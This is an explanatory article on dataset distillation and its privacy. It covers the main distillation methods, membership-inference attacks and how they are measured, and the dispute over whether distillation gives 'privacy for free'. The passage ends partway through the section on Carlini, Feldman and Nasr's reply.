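# How distilled datasets leak training records, and how DP-SGD bounds the leak

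## What dataset distillation does

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a much smaller set of synthetic examples. A model trained on the small set should perform almost as well as one trained on the original. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the technique, reduced 60,000 images of handwritten digits to ten, and a network trained on those ten still classified 94% of new digits correctly. Many researchers call the technique dataset condensation. Most of their work concerns images, though some have distilled text, audio and graphs.

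The original examples, or records, are often personal, such as medical scans or photographs of a shop's customers. An organisation that isn't allowed to share its records might still want to share a distilled set, so it matters what information about each record the set contains and who ends up with the set.

### The goal

Write $T$ for the original dataset and $S$ for the distilled set. Training a neural network on each gives two sets of weights, $\theta^T$ and $\theta^S$. The loss $L$ is a number for how wrong a network's predictions are on average. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Dataset Distillation*, define the goal as

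$$L_T(\theta^S) \simeq L_T(\theta^T), \qquad |S| \ll |T|.$$

A network trained only on the distilled set should classify held-out real images about as accurately as one trained on the original dataset. To test this, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, made five distilled sets for each experimental setting, trained 20 networks from scratch on each set and reported the average accuracy of all 100.

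The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small colour photographs divided equally among ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The size of a distilled set is given in images per class (IPC). An IPC of 10 means 100 images, or 0.2% of the original number. An IPC of 50 means 500 images, and an IPC of 1,000 means 10,000, a fifth of the original number.

Dataset distillation resembles two older techniques. Coreset selection picks a subset of the real records and leaves them unchanged. Generative models produce new images that look real but are not necessarily good training data. On CIFAR-10 at IPC 10, Zhao and colleagues found that classifiers trained on images from a simple generative network reached 27.9% accuracy, about the same as the 27.1% reached with randomly picked real images. Classifiers trained on their distilled images reached 44.9%.

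### The families of methods

The original method optimises the goal directly. Take a network with starting weights $\theta_0$, train it for one step on the distilled set with learning rate $\eta$, and measure its loss on real data. Then change the pixels of the distilled set, and the learning rate, so that this loss falls:

$$\min_{S,\,\eta}\; \ell\big(T,\; \theta_0 - \eta \nabla_\theta\, \ell(S, \theta_0)\big).$$

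Researchers call this a bilevel problem, because one optimisation (training the network) sits inside another (adjusting the images). Every round uses a new batch of real records. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got 54% accuracy from 100 distilled images, compared with 80% from the full dataset. The 54% result, like the 94% on digits, holds only for a network whose starting weights are fixed in advance. With random starting weights, a digit classifier trained on 100 distilled images reached 80%.

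In the same paper, Wang and colleagues showed that for linear regression with $D$ input dimensions, a distilled set needs at least $D$ examples to produce the best weights in one gradient step from any starting weights. They constructed such a set, with inputs that are a multiple of the identity matrix and targets that are the same multiple of the best weights. This set stores the solution directly, and its inputs don't depend on what the records look like.

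Bilevel optimisation is slow and uses a lot of memory, since the computer must work backwards through the whole inner training run. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by matching gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight in the network, how a small change in that weight would change the loss. If real and synthetic images produce the same gradients, training on either should move the network in the same direction. The objective is

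$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t} D\big(\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_t),\, \nabla_\theta L_T(\theta_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two gradients and $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps of training on the distilled set. The method handles one class at a time. It averages the gradient over a batch of 256 real images, compares it with the average over the synthetic images of that class, and adjusts the synthetic pixels to close the gap. A quantity that distillation makes equal in this way for real and synthetic data is called its matching signal.

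Kernel methods also date from 2020. Nguyen and colleagues' Kernel Inducing Points (KIP) does away with the inner training run by treating the network as infinitely wide, in which case a formula gives the result of training. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, give its objective, which splits into two steps:

$$a = (K_{ss} + \lambda I)^{-1}\, y_s, \qquad \min_{X_s}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big\| K_{ts}\, a - y_t \big\|^2.$$

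Here $X_t, y_t$ are real images and labels, $X_s, y_s$ are synthetic ones, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. Each $K$ is a table of similarities between images, as such a network would measure them. $K_{ss}$ compares the synthetic images with each other, and $K_{ts}$ compares the real images with the synthetic ones. The first step fits a regression to the synthetic images alone. The second adjusts those images until the regression's predictions for the real images, $K_{ts}\,a$, come close to the real labels. KIP therefore uses the real images and labels themselves, with the images entering through their similarity to each synthetic image.

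Distribution matching is simpler still. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, pass real and synthetic images through networks $\psi_\vartheta$ with random, untrained weights and make the average outputs (the features) agree:

$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_{\vartheta}\Big\| \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i} \psi_\vartheta(x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j} \psi_\vartheta(s_j) \Big\|^2.$$

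Distribution matching trains no network and uses only the average feature vector of a batch of real data. In under 20 minutes, it matched the results that an improved form of gradient matching took 15 hours to reach. Zhao and Bilen also showed that, in the last layer of a network, the average gradient for a class is a weighted average of features, where an image's weight grows with the error in its prediction. Gradient matching therefore gives more weight to records that the network gets wrong, while distribution matching weights all records equally.

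Both signals describe a network at a single moment, and small errors can pile up over a long training run. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, abbreviated MTT, match longer stretches of training. They first train many networks on the real data and save the weights after every pass through it. They call each sequence of saved weights an expert trajectory. Distillation then starts a "student" network from a saved point $\theta^*_t$, trains it for $N$ steps on the distilled set, and compares the result $\hat\theta_{t+N}$ with the weights that the expert reached after $M$ steps on real data, where $M$ is much larger than $N$:

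$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}.$$

Once the experts are trained, the optimisation no longer reads the training records. Apart from the images it starts from, all the information in the distilled set comes through the experts' saved weights.

MTT worked well for very small sets but did worse than random selection for large ones. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (Guo, Wang et al., 2023) traced this to the part of the trajectory MTT matches. Networks learn easy patterns early in training and hard ones late. A set of ten images can hold only the easy patterns, but a set of 10,000 also needs the unusual cases. The paper's method, DATM, therefore matches early parts of the trajectory for small sets and late parts for large ones.

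Guo and colleagues also compared the families on CIFAR-10. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, and dashes mark settings with no reported result.

| Training data | IPC 1 | IPC 10 | IPC 50 | IPC 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 15.4 | 31.0 | 50.6 | 78.4 |
| Gradient matching (2020) | 28.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 | 76.6 |
| KIP (2020) | 49.9 | 62.7 | 68.6 | – |
| Distribution matching (2021) | 26.0 | 48.9 | 63.0 | 78.8 |
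| MTT (2022) | 46.2 | 65.4 | 71.6 | – |
| DATM (2023) | 46.9 | 66.8 | 76.1 | 85.5 |
| All 50,000 records | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |

The KIP row comes from a much larger network than the others, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. At 1,000 images per class, the older methods barely beat random selection or do worse, so they are mainly useful at extreme compression. DATM is the exception, and Guo and colleagues call its result "lossless". That is relative to the 84.8% that the small three-layer network in the test reaches when trained on all 50,000 records.

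Larger datasets were harder. ImageNet-1K holds 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and Zhao and Bilen reached only 11.4% accuracy on a shrunken version of it with 50 distilled images per class. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025), a survey of work from 2023 to 2025, describes two approaches that made this scale practical. One splits the process into separate stages. SRe2L (2023), short for squeeze, recover and relabel, trains a network on the real data, generates images from the trained network alone, and then labels them with that network's predictions.

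The other approach uses generative models, and since 2025 mostly diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. *Difficulty-guided Sampling* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, which takes a diffusion model already trained on a large collection of images and trains it further on the dataset to be distilled. One extra loss term pulls each generated image towards the stored real image it least resembles, for coverage, and another pushes it away from the generated image it most resembles, for variety. The model then produces a large pool of images. The paper's own contribution is to draw the distilled set from that pool so that its mix of easy and hard images follows the mix in the original dataset. Because generation is a separate stage, making a larger distilled set takes little extra computation. This approach uses the original records directly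 to adapt the model, and again to measure their difficulty.

Much of the current work uses diffusion. In 2026, *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* appeared in April, *Self-Supervised Representation-Guided Generative Dataset Distillation* in August, and *Disentangled Embedding Optimization for Diffusion-Based Dataset Distillation* in November. The August paper also cites new work on distilling datasets for pre-trained vision models. Research on distillation with formal privacy guarantees still builds on matching methods. For example, Zheng, Dasu and colleagues (2025) build on gradient and average-feature matching in *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation*.

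### Starting images and soft labels

Two design choices apply across the matching families. The first is initialisation, the choice of images from which the optimisation starts. These can be real records, images from outside the dataset, or random noise. Zhao and colleagues tried both noise and real records for gradient matching, found the accuracy about equal, and used noise. Zhao and Bilen start from randomly chosen real records, and so do Cazenavette and colleagues. Guo and colleagues start only from real records that an expert network already classifies correctly, because the optimisation then converges faster. Zheng and colleagues start from noise.

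How far the optimisation moves the images from their starting point depends partly on the size of the distilled set. Zhao and Bilen point out that when a large set starts as a random sample of real images, its average features are already very close to those of the full dataset, so the optimisation has little mismatch to correct.

The second choice concerns labels. An ordinary, or hard, label names one class, such as cat. A soft label gives a probability for every class, for example 70% cat, 20% dog and small amounts for the rest. The original method and gradient matching fix one hard label per image, since it is difficult to learn an image and its label together when each depends on the other. Sucholutsky and Schonlau made the labels learnable in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019). They trained a digit classifier to 96% accuracy with ten images, and to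 almost 92% with five, although five hard labels could have covered at most five of the ten digits.

Later methods usually take soft labels from a network trained on the real data. In DATM, an expert network supplies the initial probabilities, and distillation then adjusts them along with the pixels. On CIFAR-100, a harder, 100-class benchmark, soft labels alone raised accuracy from 48.5% to 53.0% at 50 images per class, and from 50.8% to 55.0% when combined with matching early or late stretches. A distilled set with soft labels therefore pairs each image with a row of numbers that began as the output of a model trained on the records.

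### Who shares distilled sets, and who could attack one

The most obvious reason to distil a dataset is to save storage and training time. ImageNet-1K takes up more than 130 gigabytes, and training on it can take days. The savings grow when someone has to train many networks. Zhao and colleagues compared 720 network designs on CIFAR-10, which took 8,604 minutes with the full dataset and 19 minutes with 100 distilled images. The design they picked with the distilled images reached 84.5% accuracy after full training, against 85.9% for the one picked with all the data. Making the distilled images took about 50 minutes and only had to be done once. Distilled sets also help a model that learns one task after another, since training on a few synthetic images from earlier tasks helps it remember those tasks.

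Other uses involve passing data between organisations. In federated learning, several parties train a joint model without sending their raw data to a central server. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020 that each party distil its own data and send the result once. Also in 2020, Guang Li and colleagues distilled gastric X-ray images with soft labels, and used the word "anonymous" in their paper's title. Geng and colleagues list privacy protection among the main applications of distillation, and it is widely believed that distilled sets are private. In a commercial example from Dong and colleagues, a retail chain or a city authority records people, distils the recordings, and sends only the distilled set to a cloud company that trains the model.

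In that example, the cloud company itself might be the attacker. Dong and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which does its job properly but studies whatever it receives. It has the distilled set and the model trained on that set, knows what kind of data the original dataset contained, and has enough computing power to distil similar data of its own and compare the results. It tries to find out whether a particular record was in the original dataset.

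Guo and colleagues posted their distilled sets online with their code. This does no harm for CIFAR-10, which is already public. But if a data holder releases a set distilled from private data, they cannot take it back. Anyone can download the synthetic images and labels, including any soft labels, and sometimes a learned learning rate. They can then train any number of networks on the set and compare every synthetic image with photographs they already have.

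Some attackers have much less access. If the data holder keeps the distilled set private and only offers a model trained on it, for instance through a website, an outsider can submit an image and read the prediction but never sees the synthetic images. Anything the outsider learns about a training record has to pass through the distilled set and then the model's predictions.

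## How membership leaks are measured

Membership inference uses a distilled set, or a model trained on one, to try to learn only whether a particular record was in the original dataset. Researchers use it as the standard test for leakage, partly because a yes-or-no answer is easy to score. Attacks that recover whole records also rely on it to tell real records from plausible fabricated ones.

Learning that someone's record was in a training set can itself do harm. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. An attacker who learns that someone's blood test was in the training data also learns that the person has cancer. Membership in a dataset about the general population would reveal much less.

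*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that the threat is real only if the attacker's guesses are almost always right and the dataset covers its whole population. Without full coverage, people can plausibly deny what the attacker infers about them. Coverage matters when an attacker wants to work out someone's income from a mixed dataset, but it matters little when everyone in the dataset has the same diagnosis, because membership alone reveals it.

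### The membership game

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, describe the test as a game between a defender and an attacker:

1. Both agree on a pool of candidate records, such as the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.
2. The defender tosses a fair coin for each candidate and puts it in the private dataset if the coin lands heads.
3. The defender runs the process under test on the private dataset and releases the output, which could be a trained model, a distilled set, or a model trained on a distilled set.
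4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member" for every candidate.

The attacker knows the pool of candidate records and the distillation process, but not the coin tosses that decided which records were used. Blind guessing is right half the time, so any consistent success above 50% must come from information in the output.

Two rates describe the guesses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined the attack advantage as the difference between them:

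$$\text{advantage} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

An attacker who flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members is right 60% of the time and has an advantage of 20%, the difference between the two rates. In general, advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one only when half the candidates are members. The share of members also affects how hard the task is. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr found that one published evaluation of distillation had compared two schemes using different shares of members.

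Most attacks give each record a score and call it a member if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

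False positives matter more when members are rare. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 townspeople, of whom 1,000 are in a clinic's dataset, and the attack has a TPR of 10%. It correctly flags 100 patients. At an FPR of 5%, it also flags 4,950 people who are not in the dataset, so only about 2% of the flags are correct. At an FPR of 0.1%, it wrongly flags only 99 people, and about half of the flags are correct.

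### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it sees. Yeom and colleagues used this in a simple attack that labels a record a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested the attack on a network trained on half of CIFAR-10. It was right 60% of the time, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members, only 48% were. Some images, such as a clear photograph of a ship, get a low loss whether or not the network trained on them, so a single threshold for all records misclassifies easy non-members as members.

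The same paper introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, which judges each record against its own history. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random halves of the pool. Each record is in the training data of about half of them (the IN models) and missing from the rest (the OUT models).
2. For a given record, the attacker notes the confidence $p$ that each shadow model assigns to the correct label, and rescales it as $\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The rescaled values roughly follow a normal distribution, while raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1.
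3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the IN values and another to the OUT values.
4. The attacker queries the target model on the record and computes how much more likely its answer is under the IN distribution:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

A ratio well above 1 points to membership. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same FPR finds more members than one that thresholds the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it uses one number per query and assumes normal distributions. If the target model was trained on a distilled set, every shadow run has to include the distillation too.

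An invented example shows the difference from the loss attack. The target model gives two frog photographs the same confidence, 0.95, so their losses are identical and the rescaled value is $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ for both. All standard deviations are 1.

| | Ordinary frog photo | Odd frog photo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of IN models | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Mean of OUT models | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Likelihood ratio at 2.94 | 0.86 | 76 |
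| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.5% | 46% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.98 |

For the odd photo, the IN curve has a height of 0.398 at 2.94 and the OUT curve has a height of 0.0052, a ratio of about 76. If the photo had an even chance of being in the dataset, the attacker can be almost 99% sure it was a member. If only one candidate in a hundred was a member, the same ratio gives a probability of about 43%. For the ordinary photo, any model would give 0.95, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

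With 256 shadow models, Carlini, Chien and colleagues identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100 at an FPR of 0.1%. The attack's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.8%, not much above the loss attack's 59.4%. They also tested an offline version that needs less compute because it trains only OUT models. It measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member. In the example, the odd photo would reach 2.94 or more only 0.16% of the time if it were a non-member.

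### Cheaper attacks

Later work has mostly tried to cut the number of shadow models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) proposed RMIA, which needs only one or two. RMIA measures how much more confident the target model is about a record than the shadow models are, and does the same for many other random records. The record's score is the share of those records for which this measure is lower. With one or two shadow models, RMIA's TPR at low FPR was two to four times that of earlier attacks.

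Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models without training any models themselves. They used a single existing model as the reference and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Some of the attacks' success may reflect differences between hospitals, because the members and non-members came from different ones.

Researchers disagree about whether RMIA is also the stronger attack when computing power is plentiful. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that it beats LiRA at any level of computing power. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, point to later comparisons in which LiRA finds substantially more members at 0.1% FPR once the attacker has more than 128 shadow models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still uses LiRA as the main benchmark. *Predicting Privacy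 Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes another recent attack, by Galichin and colleagues (2025), who train the shadow models to copy the target's predictions and report better results than LiRA, though training still takes most of the computation.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a hospital's private dataset contains 25,000 scans from a pool of 50,000. The hospital publishes the 250 most unusual scans in the dataset and reveals nothing about the others. An attacker who flags exactly those 250 has a TPR of 1% and an FPR of zero, so the advantage is 1% and the AUC is 0.505. By either measure the release looks almost perfectly private, even though it fully exposes 250 patients' scans. A different release might give the attacker a 50.5% chance of guessing correctly whether each scan is in the dataset. The advantage would also be 1%, but the attacker couldn't be confident about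 any patient.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr point out that an attack can completely expose an identifiable tenth of a dataset even when its true-positive rate (TPR) across the whole dataset is only 1.22 times its false-positive rate (FPR). For example, an attacker who classifies that tenth perfectly and tosses a coin for the rest has a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. This measure favors attacks that identify a few members with high confidence over attacks that do slightly better than guessing on everyone. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) connects it to the "reasonably likely" standard for singling a person out in European data protection law. At 0.1% FPR, an attack on the imaginary hospital has a TPR of about 1.1%, eleven times what guessing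 would achieve, so the leak shows up.

It can still vanish in a larger pool. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a "name and shame" scheme, which outputs 1 if one particular person is in the dataset and 0 if not. Measured over a pool $D$, no attack on it can do better than

$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}.$$

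With 50,000 candidates and an FPR of 0.1%, that is 0.102%. The scheme passes the test and fully exposes its one victim.

Real models also leak unevenly. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure the TPR and FPR for each image. The TPR at 0.1% FPR was about 4% pooled over all images and 99.9% for the most vulnerable image. The most exposed images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous, or odd, such as a boat on land. Knolle and colleagues found the same pattern in seven medical datasets, using 200 target models for each. The attack's pooled results were close to guessing, but it succeeded almost perfectly on a few patients. Small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed records.

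### Canaries

A defence should therefore be judged by how well it protects the most vulnerable records. Measuring the leakage of one record at an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of training runs, which is impractical for routine use. Aerni and colleagues instead plant 500 canaries, records designed to be about as exposed as the worst real one, and add each one to a random half of 64 training sets. This gives 16,000 cases in which a canary is absent, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms.

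The measured TPR depends heavily on which images are used as canaries. Attacking 500 random images gives a TPR of about 4%, the same as the pooled figure. The single most vulnerable image gives 99.9%, but the 500 most vulnerable real images give 63%, because vulnerability falls off quickly after the worst few. Images with random wrong labels come close to 99.9%. A network can't learn a random label from other images, so it has to memorise it, and each canary has little effect on the others. Pictures of boats on land would work less well in bulk, since 500 of them would teach the network that boats can be on land.

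Mislabelled canaries don't suit self-supervised learning, which first trains most of the network without labels, so Aerni and colleagues used images from outside the dataset instead and reached a TPR of up to 65%. Across five defences, the TPR on well-chosen canaries was between two and more than fifty times the TPR on random images. The choice of canaries also changed how the defences ranked. One defence, which trains its final model only on generated images, appeared to be among the most private when tested on random images, but on mislabelled canaries it had the second-highest TPR of the five, at 72.2%.

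### How realistic the measurements are

Some researchers think the usual tests exaggerate the danger. Jebreel and colleagues re-ran LiRA against networks trained with stronger precautions against overfitting (a much lower loss on training records than on new ones). On CIFAR-10, the TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, and to 0.5% for networks that had also been pre-trained on a large public image collection. Test accuracy rose slightly in both cases. When they set thresholds from shadow models alone, as a real attacker would have to, and assumed that one candidate in a hundred was a member, LiRA's "member" guesses against these networks were right only about two thirds of the time on average. The records that LiRA flagged at very low FPRs also changed considerably from one run to the next.

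These are still pooled rates, so they reveal little about the most vulnerable records. Knolle and colleagues also took precautions against overfitting, and still found patients whose membership the attack identified almost perfectly. On a set of skin images, a large network pre-trained on 14 million pictures was more accurate than a small one trained from scratch. But the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95 for one patient in ten with the large network, and for none with the small one. Pre-training did not protect those patients, although the size of the network probably explains much of the difference.

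*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes two technical faults in common practice. One is that researchers usually draw all their shadow datasets from one fixed pool, so the datasets overlap and the models vary less than they would with fresh data. If each dataset takes half the pool, the measured variance can be about half its true value, which makes the IN and OUT distributions look further apart than they are. Correcting for this would lower the odd frog's AUC from 0.98 to 0.93. This may overcorrect, since some of the variance comes from randomness in training, which the fixed pool doesn't affect.

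The other fault comes from applying one threshold to the pooled scores of many records. With a likelihood-ratio threshold of 10, the odd frog would produce a false positive in 1.2% of runs and the ordinary frog in fewer than one in a million. The reported FPR is an average, so it may not match the rate for either record. Jälkö and colleagues show that the offline version of LiRA avoids this, because its score measures how unusual a confidence is for each record.

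In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) applied the canary test to distilled datasets. They used 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images as canaries and trained 32 shadow models, with each canary in the private data of 16 of the models. They reported the TPR at 0.1% FPR, which depended heavily on the initialisation. They criticised earlier evaluations of distillation for relying on AUC, testing models with only about 60% accuracy, and leaving out the worst case. Their attacker sees only the final model, not the synthetic images, so a low TPR does not show that the distilled set itself is safe to publish.

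## The claim that distillation protects privacy by itself

The best-known argument that distilled sets are private comes from Dong and colleagues, in the same paper as their retail chain example. They argue that distillation, which researchers developed to reduce the computation needed for training, also hides which records were in the original dataset, so a data holder gets "privacy for free". The paper won one of ten outstanding paper awards at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners* (2022). That September, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr published a reply disputing both the proof and the experiments.

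Dong and colleagues wanted to use distillation to replace image generators trained with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the probability of any output. Epsilon (ε) measures this limit, and smaller values mean less leakage. These generators meet the limit by adding noise during training, which makes their images poor training data. Distillation adds no such noise, so Dong and colleagues relied on averaging to explain why one record should barely affect the result.

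### The argument from averages

The proof concerns distribution matching, which adjusts the synthetic images of a class until their average features equal those of the real images. Dong and colleagues replace the network that computes the features with a single random matrix $W$. It has $k$ rows, and its entries come from a standard normal distribution. For a class with $n$ records and $m$ synthetic images, the loss becomes

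$$\mathbb{E}_W\big\|W(\bar x - \bar s)\big\|^2 = k\,\|\bar x - \bar s\|^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the real images and $\bar s$ the mean of the synthetic ones. The loss depends on the synthetic images only through their mean, so its gradient is the same for all of them. The optimisation therefore moves every image by the same amount and stops when the two means coincide. An image that starts at $s_j^0$ ends at

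$$s_j = s_j^0 + \bar x - \bar s^{\,0}.$$

Suppose each image is a single number and a class has five records: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Their mean is 6. Two synthetic images start from the records 2 and 8, whose mean is 5, so both move up by 1 and end at 3 and 9. Without the record 10, the mean of the other four would be 5, and the synthetic images would stay at 2 and 8. That one record moved each synthetic image by 1. In general, removing a record $x$ moves each image by

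$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big\|x - \bar x_{\text{others}}\big\| \le \frac{2B}{n},$$

where $B$ is the greatest length an image can have as a list of numbers. In a class of 5,000 records whose others also averaged 5, the record 10 would move the synthetic images by only 0.001.

This holds only for records that are not among the starting images, and the proof doesn't cover the ones that are. If the record 2 were missing and the first image started from 10 instead, the result would be 8 and 6, so the first image would change from 3 to 8.

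The next step goes from the distilled set to a model trained on it. Dong and colleagues assume that training draws the weights $\theta$ at random, with the probability

$$p(\theta \mid S) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, s_j)\Big),$$

so that weights with a low total loss are the most likely. They justify the randomness by noting that two training runs on the same data give different weights. They also assume that moving an image by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$. The rest follows in three steps:

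1. Removing one record moves each synthetic image by at most $2B/n$, which changes the loss on it by at most $2LB/n$.
2. The total loss over the $m$ synthetic images then changes by at most $2LBm/n$, whatever the weights.
3. The probability of any particular set of weights therefore changes only by a factor close to 1 when $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

Dong and colleagues report a leakage "of order" $m/n$, which is 0.01 for a distilled set 1% as large as the original.

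That statement leaves out the constants. Including the change in the normalizing constant, the log of the probability ratio is at most $4LBm/n$. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to about 55, so with $B = 55$ and $m/n = 0.01$ the limit is about $2.2L$. Ordinary training doesn't cap $L$, so the limit could be small enough to protect privacy or too large to be useful.

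The result also covers only the trained model, while the attacker that Dong and colleagues describe, a curious cloud company, holds the distilled set. Once the starting images are fixed, the distilled set contains no randomness, and its mean is exactly the mean of the records. In the example, anyone who sees the synthetic images 3 and 9 knows that the records average 6. If they also know that there were five records and that four of them were 2, 4, 6 and 8, they can calculate that the fifth was $5 \times 6 - 20 = 10$. The same subtraction works in a class of 5,000, although each record there has only a tiny effect on the mean. Few real attackers know all the other records, but differential privacy is meant to hold even against those who do.

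Practical distillation uses non-linear networks, for which the argument is looser. Dong and colleagues show that for a two-layer network, each synthetic image moves towards a weighted average of the records, with weights that depend on the angle between the record and the synthetic image. On CIFAR-10, they observed that the means of the real and synthetic images drew closer during distillation, though more slowly with the convolutional networks that people use. They also noticed that some synthetic horses looked like the average of a group of similar photographs, such as brown horses facing right on grass. If so, a record's weight is one over the size of its group, which could be much more than $1/n$ for an unusual photograph.

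### What Dong and colleagues measured

The experiments used CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces, which the network had to classify by gender). In each run, Dong and colleagues split a dataset randomly into two halves, distilled one half, trained a small convolutional network on the distilled set and attacked that network. They repeated this ten times for the simple attack that guesses "member" when the loss is low. The table gives the attack advantage in per cent, for distribution matching and a distilled set 1% as large as the half it was distilled from.

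| What the network trained on | Who the attacker had to tell apart | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of the real records | Chosen records and other private records | 21.0 | 92.8 | 84.0 |
| Distilled set, started from real records | Starting records and other private records | 83.7 | 64.2 | 47.0 |
| Distilled set, started from noise | All members and non-members | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.6 |

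With noise initialisation, the attack did no better than guessing. Improved gradient matching and KIP gave similar results, with every attack advantage between −1.8% and 1.3%. Dong and colleagues also ran the stronger likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, with 256 shadow runs for distribution matching and 64 for KIP. The area under the curve stayed below 0.51 throughout.

Real initialisation leaked heavily, as the formula predicts, because a synthetic image that starts from a record stays close to it. On FashionMNIST, the attack did four times as well against the distilled set as against real images. Dong and colleagues suspect that the synthetic versions of greyscale images contain extra features that networks memorise easily. They suggest starting from records whose presence hardly changes a model's output, but say that an attacker can still infer the membership of starting records.

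All these attacks targeted the trained model, although the assumed attacker also has the synthetic images. That omission matters because Dong and colleagues found a leak in a conditional generative network only when they attacked the generator directly. Attacks on classifiers trained on its images had an advantage of about zero, while the direct attack reached 23% on CelebA. For the distilled images, they looked up the most similar real faces and found that the outlines matched but details such as the eyes differed. This check would catch a copied photograph, but it does not test whether someone can infer membership from the synthetic images.

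To compare distillation with differentially private generators, Dong and colleagues computed an "empirical epsilon" from LiRA's results,

$$\hat\varepsilon = \ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

The paper reported an empirical ε of 2.30 for distribution matching on FashionMNIST, which corresponds to an attack whose true positive rate is ten times its false positive rate. The distilled set, at 1% of the original size, gave a test accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 55.1% for images from DP-MERF, a private generator with a guaranteed ε of 2. The paper warns that the empirical value is not equivalent to the real ε, but it still compares the two and concludes that distillation is the better option.

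### The baseline in the reply

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr start with the 92.8% in the table, which is the CIFAR-10 figure for the simplest form of "distillation", training on a random 1% of the private records. The gap between that figure and the 1.06% for distribution matching from noise doesn't show how much privacy distillation adds, because the two numbers come from different tests. For the random subset, half of the candidates were records that the network had trained on. For distribution matching, the candidates were all of CIFAR-10, and half of them were in the private dataset.

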